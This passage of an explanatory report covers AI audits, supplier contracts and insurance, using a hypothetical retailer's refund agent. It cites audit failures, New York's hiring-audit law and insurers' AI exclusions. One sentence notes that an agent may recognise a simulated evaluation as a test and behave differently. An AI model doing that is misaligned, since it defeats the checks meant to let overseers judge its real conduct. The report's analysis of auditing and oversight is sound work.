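Michael Power, a British professor of accounting, doubted that more auditing meant more control. In *The Audit Society* (1997) he described how audits had spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. Auditors could not easily judge whether a lecture was good, so they checked the system that was supposed to make lectures good, and universities reorganised themselves to produce the paperwork. The audits reassured the public whether or not the teaching improved, and Power called them rituals of verification. Verma and colleagues quote his description of auditing as "an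 active process of making things auditable".

An AI audit could easily have the same problem. Suppose an auditor asks the retailer to record a reason for every refusal. The agent can write 1,000 fluent reasons a day, and the auditor can report that the retailer documented every decision, although nobody knows whether the reasons are true. An auditor who reopened 300 refusals and compared them with the returns policy would learn how many of those customers had lost money. Power's argument applies mainly to audits that examine only the paperwork. An organisation can guard against this by asking what result would have made the audit fail.

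### Financial auditing before and after Enron

Power's doubts seemed justified when Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding large debts in partnerships linked to it. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. Andersen had earned about $52 million from Enron in 2000, including about $27 million for services other than auditing, and could have lost that income if it had refused to approve them.

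In 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and gave independent board committees the job of appointing and overseeing the auditors. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards for auditors, inspects their work and can punish them.

The reforms did not remove the basic conflict of interest, because companies still pay their own auditors. In its 2023 inspections, the PCAOB found serious deficiencies in about 46% of the audits it reviewed. It picks riskier audits to review, so the share among all audits is probably lower. Brundage and colleagues also describe a persistent "expectations gap", in which the public believes a clean audit rules out fraud while auditors promise much less.

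Like US financial auditing, the White House accord has an outside auditor and a board committee, but it has no counterpart to the PCAOB. Brundage and colleagues want a public authority to fill that role by approving the standards, while private firms do the audits. They doubt that governments could do most of the auditing themselves, since few can recruit enough specialists or keep up with new models. Financial auditors also had agreed accounting rules long before Enron, whereas AI auditors are still working out what to measure.

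### New York's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, required audits of some AI tools before there were good standards for auditing them. An employer that uses certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor test them for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates that it uses the tools. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8.

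American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum and does not require employers to act on a bad result, according to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024). Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools.

Researchers checked the websites of 267 employers with open jobs in the city and found only 14 audit reports and 12 notices to candidates, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*. The study, *Null Compliance* (2024), is named for the difficulty of interpreting such results. A missing audit may mean that an employer broke the law or that it decided the law did not apply.

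For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours finding 116 audits. Some relied on test data instead of results from real applicants, and many lacked information on applicants' race or sex. Missing data can change the result. Suppose that in the example above the tool had also rejected 20 women who left the question about sex blank. Including them would lower the selection rate for women to 40 out of 120, or 33%, and the ratio from 0.8 to 0.67.

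According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the city's rules also do not specify how auditors get access to a tool, what evidence they should collect or how to interpret it. An audit may cover only the tool, although a recruiter who reads its ranking also affects who gets the job.

Enforcement was weak too. In December 2025 the state comptroller, New York's public auditor, reported that the city agency responsible for the law had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Three-quarters of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the agency. The agency has agreed to most of the recommended changes.

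Better criteria could help. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), by practitioners who carry out such audits, adapts the method of financial auditing, in which auditors work to criteria set in advance. Its criteria for the New York law cover the impact ratio and also how the employer governs the tool and assesses its risks. But even a thorough audit would not help a rejected applicant if nobody had to act on it.

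### Independence and access

An auditor with no financial ties to a company can still miss what the company missed. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades audits of AI agents from 0 to 3 on each of three scales, and an audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three.

One scale covers who controls the auditor. A company that reviews itself scores 0. A separate firm that the company pays scores 2, and most outside auditors of algorithms fall into this group. An auditor scores 3 only if someone other than the company appoints and pays it and it has enforceable rights of access. Another scale measures how many components the auditor's AI tools share with the system under audit. The last scale covers who could have altered the evidence. The agent's own account of its work scores 0, and a log that the provider controls scores 1.

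Suppose the integrator pays a respected firm (2), which studies the provider's logs (1) with an AI reviewer built on the same model as the refund agent (0). The reviewer's score brings the whole audit to 0, even if everyone at the firm is honest.

Ghanem and Al-Bander borrow a formula from reliability engineering to show how far shared components limit the benefit of adding more auditors. If γ is the share of faults that every auditor built on the same components will miss, and *q* is each auditor's chance of missing any other fault, the chance that a fault gets past *k* such auditors is

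γ + (1 − γ) × *q*ᵏ.

If every auditor misses the same 15% of faults (γ = 15%) and each independently misses 20% of the rest (*q* = 20%), one auditor misses 32% of all faults and two together miss about 18%. Adding more auditors cannot reduce the share missed below 15%.

In practice nobody knows γ. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that a typical internal audit, with a human team, a second AI agent and the provider's logs, would reveal only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. That figure depends on assumed values. Counting only the lowest grade is also harsh, since clerks who recheck 300 refunds by hand learn something even from imperfect logs. The three separate grades are more informative than the overall one.

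Relying on evidence from the company under audit has caused problems in financial auditing too. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 when €1.9 billion that it claimed to hold turned out to be missing. Its auditor, EY, had approved its accounts for years, reportedly without checking with the Singapore bank that was supposed to hold much of the cash.

Access is a separate problem from independence. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators have only the access to a model that ordinary customers have. Developers fear leaks, but auditors could work on the developer's premises, on monitored computers and under confidentiality agreements, as already happens when one company buys another. If a developer withheld something without a good reason, the auditor would assume the worst and say so in the report.

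Having customers pay the auditor would help. If 500 companies that use the same model each contributed $1,000, they could commission a level 1 audit costing $500,000. Once the report was public, companies that had paid nothing would benefit too. Each company would therefore have a reason to leave the payment to others, so a trade association might have to collect the money. The developer would also have to give access to an auditor it had not chosen.

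### When an update dates the report

Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate report on an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks. If a supplier replaces its model every month and an audit takes three weeks, the report describes the current version for about a week. New York's law allows an employer to rely on an audit for a year. The DeepMind review appeared in April 2026, ten months after the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

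An audit can go out of date even if the model stays the same, because changing the returns policy or the agent's instructions, tools or filters can alter what the agent decides.

Brundage and colleagues propose that each report list the conditions on which it depends, such as the model version and its settings, and lapse or drop to a lower level when one of them changes materially. Auditors would examine things that change slowly, such as management, once or twice a year, review each major release, and use automatic monitoring for whatever changes from day to day. Nobody has yet agreed how large a change must be to count as material. If every edit to the instructions cancelled the report, suppliers might stop fixing small faults, but a looser rule might have missed the Christmas policy change.

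The retailer can divide the work similarly. An outside auditor could examine how the integrator tests a new model and whether it warns customers before switching, since this procedure probably changes less often than the model. The retailer's own clerks could then sample the agent's decisions after each change, which takes them a day or two at most. Once a year, an outsider could repeat the clerks' work on the original claims and, like the auditors at the Dutch agency DUO, look for patterns such as more refusals for customers with foreign names.

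## Can contracts and insurance cover the remaining risk?

However carefully the retailer tests and monitors its refund agent, some wrong decisions will get through. The retailer can try to negotiate contracts that make its suppliers pay for them, or it can buy insurance. Either way, it still has to answer to the customer.

### What a contract can shift

Four kinds of clause matter most to an organisation that buys an AI system.

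| Clause | What it does | Weakness in the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Indemnity | The supplier pays claims that outsiders bring against its customer | It is worth no more than the integrator can afford |
| Liability cap | Limits what one company can owe the other | A low cap leaves most of a large loss with the retailer |
| Audit right | Lets the customer or its auditor inspect the supplier's records | The integrator cannot open the model developer's records |
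| Notice of model changes | The supplier gives warning before it replaces the model | The integrator can only pass on the warning it gets |

These clauses bind only the companies that agreed to them. The customer whose kitchen burned after the agent told her that a scorched kettle was safe can sue the retailer regardless of the terms of its contract with the integrator, and a regulator can fine the retailer. The retailer then has to recover the money from the integrator, which may dispute the claim or be bankrupt. Some courts also refuse to enforce a promise to pay another company's fine.

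### One provider's terms

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which apply to businesses that use its Claude models, leave almost the whole cost of AI errors with the customer. Anthropic supplies its services and their outputs "as is" and does not promise accuracy. The customer must judge whether the outputs suit its purpose and whether a person should review them. If Anthropic is still liable, it pays at most the customer's fees for the previous 12 months, and nothing for lost profits or other indirect losses. As far as the law allows, these limits apply even if Anthropic was negligent.

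The indemnity is narrow too. Anthropic will defend a customer against claims that Anthropic's service or its outputs infringe someone's intellectual property, but not against claims by people harmed by a wrong answer. In return, the customer indemnifies Anthropic against third-party claims over data the customer supplied or uses that break Anthropic's usage policy.

If the retailer bought a model directly on these terms and paid two cents a claim, its fees would come to $73,000 a year. If a fault in the model made the agent overpay by $480,000, the retailer could recover at most $73,000, and probably nothing, because the developer never promised accuracy.

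The main terms give customers no right to audit Anthropic and do not require it to announce a change of model. Anthropic must give 30 days' notice if it ends the contract without a particular reason. It can suspend the service sooner, for instance if the law prohibits it from continuing, and owes nothing for the customer's resulting losses.

According to Reworked, a magazine about workplace technology, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google also refuse to guarantee accuracy, and providers typically cap damages at a year's fees. A 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement makes the customer "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs". Meta requires businesses to indemnify it for claims over the AI agents they use, according to Under30CEO's *AI Liability*, which relies on other press reports.

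Providers can reasonably argue for these limits, because a developer that earns two cents from a refund decision cannot see what is at stake in it, and the retailer can set a spending cap where the developer can't. The argument is weaker for faults that only the developer could have found. The law firm Clifford Chance's guide, *Agentic AI and the liability gap your contracts may not cover* (2026), suggests that customers get better terms only through hard negotiation. A large bank may manage that with a model developer. The retailer has a better chance with its integrator, because it may be an important customer there. It could ask for a higher liability cap, 30 days' notice of a new model and copies of the logs after an incident.

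### How insurers price a risk

An insurer first estimates how often losses happen (frequency) and how large they are (severity). If 1,000 retailers each have a 2% chance a year of losing $500,000, the insurer can expect 20 claims a year costing $10 million in total, or $10,000 per policy. It then adds its expenses, profit and the cost of holding enough reserves for a bad year.

The size of the reserve depends on correlation, the tendency of losses to happen together. If every retailer's losses have separate causes, there will be no more than 31 claims in 99 years out of 100. If instead all 1,000 retailers use agents built on the same model, and a fault in that model is the only danger, the average loss stays the same, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $500 million in one year out of 50. The table assumes that each dollar in reserve costs the insurer eight cents a year.

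| | Separate causes | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average claims per year | $10 million | $10 million |
| Claims in a 1-in-100 bad year | $15.5 million | $500 million |
| Reserve needed beyond the average | $5.5 million | $490 million |
| Cost of the reserve per policy | $440 | $39,200 |
| Premium before expenses and profit | $10,440 | $49,200 |

Few retailers would pay $49,200 a year to insure against a $500,000 loss they expect once in 50 years, since setting aside the same premiums would cover the loss in about ten years.

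Real groups of policies fall between these extremes, but even a weak correlation matters. If *v* is the variance of one policy's yearly loss, *n* the number of policies and ρ the correlation between any two of them, then

variance of total losses = *n* × *v* × [1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ].

With 1,000 policies and ρ = 0.01, the part in square brackets is about 11, so the yearly total varies about 3.3 times as widely (the square root of 11) as it would if the losses were unrelated. Selling more policies usually makes an insurer's results steadier, but it helps much less when the policies share a cause of loss.

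Nobody knows ρ, the correlation between policyholders' losses, for AI agents. Two retailers may buy from different integrators without knowing that both use the same model, and even models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes. The frequency of claims is also uncertain. In October 2026 John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said there had been very few AI claims so far, according to Saini's *Les exclusions générales relatives à l'IA dans les polices d'assurance*. Last year's claims may also be a poor guide if every policyholder has changed its model since. According to the law firm Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, insurers that have cut back their cover cite the opacity of AI systems, the difficulty of modelling losses and the possibility of very large-scale harm.

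Insurers may be unable to cover the largest losses. Hunton's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* reports that Anthropic, when preparing to sell shares to the public, warned investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. But most claims are not for catastrophes. Nick Studer, who runs Marsh's brokerage business, told analysts that AI mostly changes risks that insurers already know, and that he was not sure any risk was unique to AI. A missed tumour or a misleading answer about a kettle usually harms one person at a time, and insurers have covered similar mistakes by people for decades.

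Insurance can also make policyholders less careful, a problem known as moral hazard. A retailer with full cover for overpayments, for example, might stop sampling its agent's decisions. Insurers reduce this problem with a deductible, the part of each loss that the policyholder pays. They also face adverse selection, because the companies most likely to make a claim are the most eager to buy cover. The Geneva Association (2025), an insurance industry research body, commissioned a survey of 600 people who decide or influence what insurance their companies buy. More than 90% of respondents thought their companies needed cover for AI risks, and interest tended to be higher at companies that used generative AI heavily or had already suffered a serious incident.

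### Exclusions in 2026

Most existing policies do not mention AI. If a retailer's liability policy covers a fire caused by a clerk's bad advice, it may also cover one caused by an AI agent's bad advice, because nothing excludes it. Insurers call this "silent" cover. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risks are covered this way, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal story reprinted by Hindustan Times.

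In the United States, many insurers use standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. Since January 2026, ISO has offered three optional generative AI exclusions for commercial general liability insurance, the basic policy that pays when a business injures someone or damages their property.

| Form | Cover it removes for harm arising from generative AI | Example at the retailer |
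|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" such as defamation | The kitchen fire after the agent called the kettle safe |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only | The agent tells another shop that an honest customer is a thief |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under separate cover for products and finished work | An AI-written safety leaflet leads to a burn |

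The forms exclude any harm "arising out of" generative AI, however small its role. A building contractor who used AI for one estimate might lose cover for a later claim on that job, as Rosanes (2026) explains in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*. American courts interpret exclusions narrowly and in favour of cover, which gives policyholders some protection, according to the law firm Jones Day's *"A-Eye" on Coverage*. As of July 2026, no leading case had yet established how the courts would read the AI exclusions.

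Nobody has published a reliable count of the insurers that use these forms. Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, found 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions in state filings up to 31 July, and 2,369 of them were already in force. But one insurer may file several forms in dozens of states, and a filing shows only that it may use a form, not that the form is in any policy. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had all filed to adopt the ISO forms or their own equivalents by April, but these filings don't show that the exclusion is on thousands of policies. AIG told the Wall Street Journal that it adopts ISO's forms automatically, and a Verisk executive who helped write them did not know how many insurers were adopting them, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer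 Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). In November, lawyers who represent policyholders still described the rollout as limited in Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*.

The insurer W.R. Berkley has written a much broader exclusion, which it calls "absolute", for policies that cover directors, professional mistakes and the management of pension plans. It removes cover for claims arising from any use of AI by anyone, including a policyholder's failure to notice that a third party's content came from an AI system. Its definition of AI includes any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions, which, read literally, might include an email spam filter. This breadth may weaken the exclusion, because courts usually interpret ambiguous wording against the insurer.

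Two policies that both seem to cover AI can also leave a claim uncovered. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* describes a hypothetical case in which software writes up a medical consultation and invents a critical note, causing a fatal misdiagnosis. If a doctor read the note and missed the error, the hospital's malpractice policy should pay. If the note triggered a prescription automatically, the malpractice insurer might argue that no professional had provided a service, while the hospital's general liability policy excludes professional services.

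### Specialist cover and its conditions

Some insurers now sell policies specifically for AI. The reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. Testudo, a British company that works with the Lloyd's of London market, designed a policy for businesses that use other companies' generative AI. It covers financial loss from wrong outputs as well as injury, property damage, defamation and leaked data, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. The American insurer Cowbell plans to start covering small and medium-sized firms in January 2027 for cases where their AI agents exceed their authority or act without a required approval, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*.

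Insurers often price these policies by running the AI system on simulated cases to estimate how often it makes mistakes. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up backed by Lloyd's, has written a standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, and combines certification with insurance. Either method gives the retailer some outside evidence about its agent, though a simulation may be misleading if the agent recognises it as a test.

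Policy conditions can exclude the systems that most need cover. According to Bloomberg Law, some policies cover only a named model used for its stated purpose, and others exclude "black-box" systems that the policyholder cannot explain. The retailer could pay for a policy with that exclusion for years and then find that it never covered the refund agent.

None of these policies would have helped much in January. If the agent wrongly refused 400 refunds averaging $40, the retailer owed its customers $16,000, which is probably less than the deductible. Liability policies also rarely pay what a business already owes under its own contracts.

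### Insurers as private regulators

Insurers have sometimes made a dangerous technology safer. In 1865 the boilers of the steamboat *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi, killing more than 1,100 people. A year later, engineers and businessmen founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which sent inspectors to examine the boilers it insured. Owners who ignored the inspectors could lose their cover.

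*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how insurance could encourage better controls on AI. Companies adopt the controls to get lower premiums, the controls become cheaper and more standard as they spread, and more companies can then afford to use AI safely. An insurer does not have to understand a model to do this. It can ask whether the refund agent has an hourly payment cap, who can switch it off and how many decisions the clerks check, much as a fire insurer asks about sprinklers.

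AI insurers have a harder job than boiler insurers did. A boiler inspector could look for corrosion, and boilers of the same make did not all fail at once, as copies of an AI model can. The boiler was also the same one the inspector had seen the year before, whereas an agent's model may have changed since it was last inspected. Even with boilers, private inspection was not enough. After an explosion killed 58 people at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, in 1905, the state made its own boiler rules.

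An insurer that excludes AI has no reason to inspect it, so each exclusion leaves fewer companies with money at stake in safer agents. Insurers that offer cover compete for customers who dislike inspections, and Testudo planned to sell its policy without "invasive, time-consuming audits". David Sacks, a venture capitalist on the White House's AI task force, has suggested that insurers could in some cases deny cover to a company's directors over a safety problem that staff reported internally. That would strengthen the voluntary White House accord on AI, as Sacks intends, but it would also give directors a reason to prefer that staff didn't write such reports.

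Insurers also try to limit their own losses, which does not always protect the public. Customers who never complain about a wrongful refusal cost the insurer nothing, so it has no financial reason to look for them.

Cyber insurance followed a similar path, from silent cover through exclusions to a separate market, and many cyber insurers now require basic security measures. AI insurance may develop the same way. But businesses could already buy separate cyber policies when ISO dealt with cyber risk in its standard forms. According to Rosanes, no state-approved insurance product had replaced the excluded AI cover by August 2026. Marsh, which makes its money arranging insurance, has told insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that it will advise clients to look elsewhere. For now, there is stronger evidence that insurers are withdrawing AI cover than that they are making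 AI safer.

### What the retailer should keep and what it should insure

The hourly cap limits the cost of a six-hour fault to $120,000, which a large retailer can afford without insurance. Injuries, fires and defamation could cost far more, so the retailer should ask its insurer in writing, before each renewal, whether its policies cover them when an AI agent is involved. Large companies can also set up their own insurer, called a captive, to cover gaps between policies, as Fenwick suggests. A captive spreads a loss over several years but not over other companies, so the company still pays for all of it.

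Contracts and insurance also depend on each other. If a policy covers only a named model, the retailer may lose its cover when the integrator switches models, so it needs notice of the change in time to tell the insurer. The retailer can also require the integrator to carry its own insurance, which makes an indemnity from a small company worth more.

The retailer may not find insurance it can afford for some uses. The insurer may lack data, so this does not prove that those uses are dangerous. But if the retailer could not survive an uninsured loss from a task, it should not give the agent that task.
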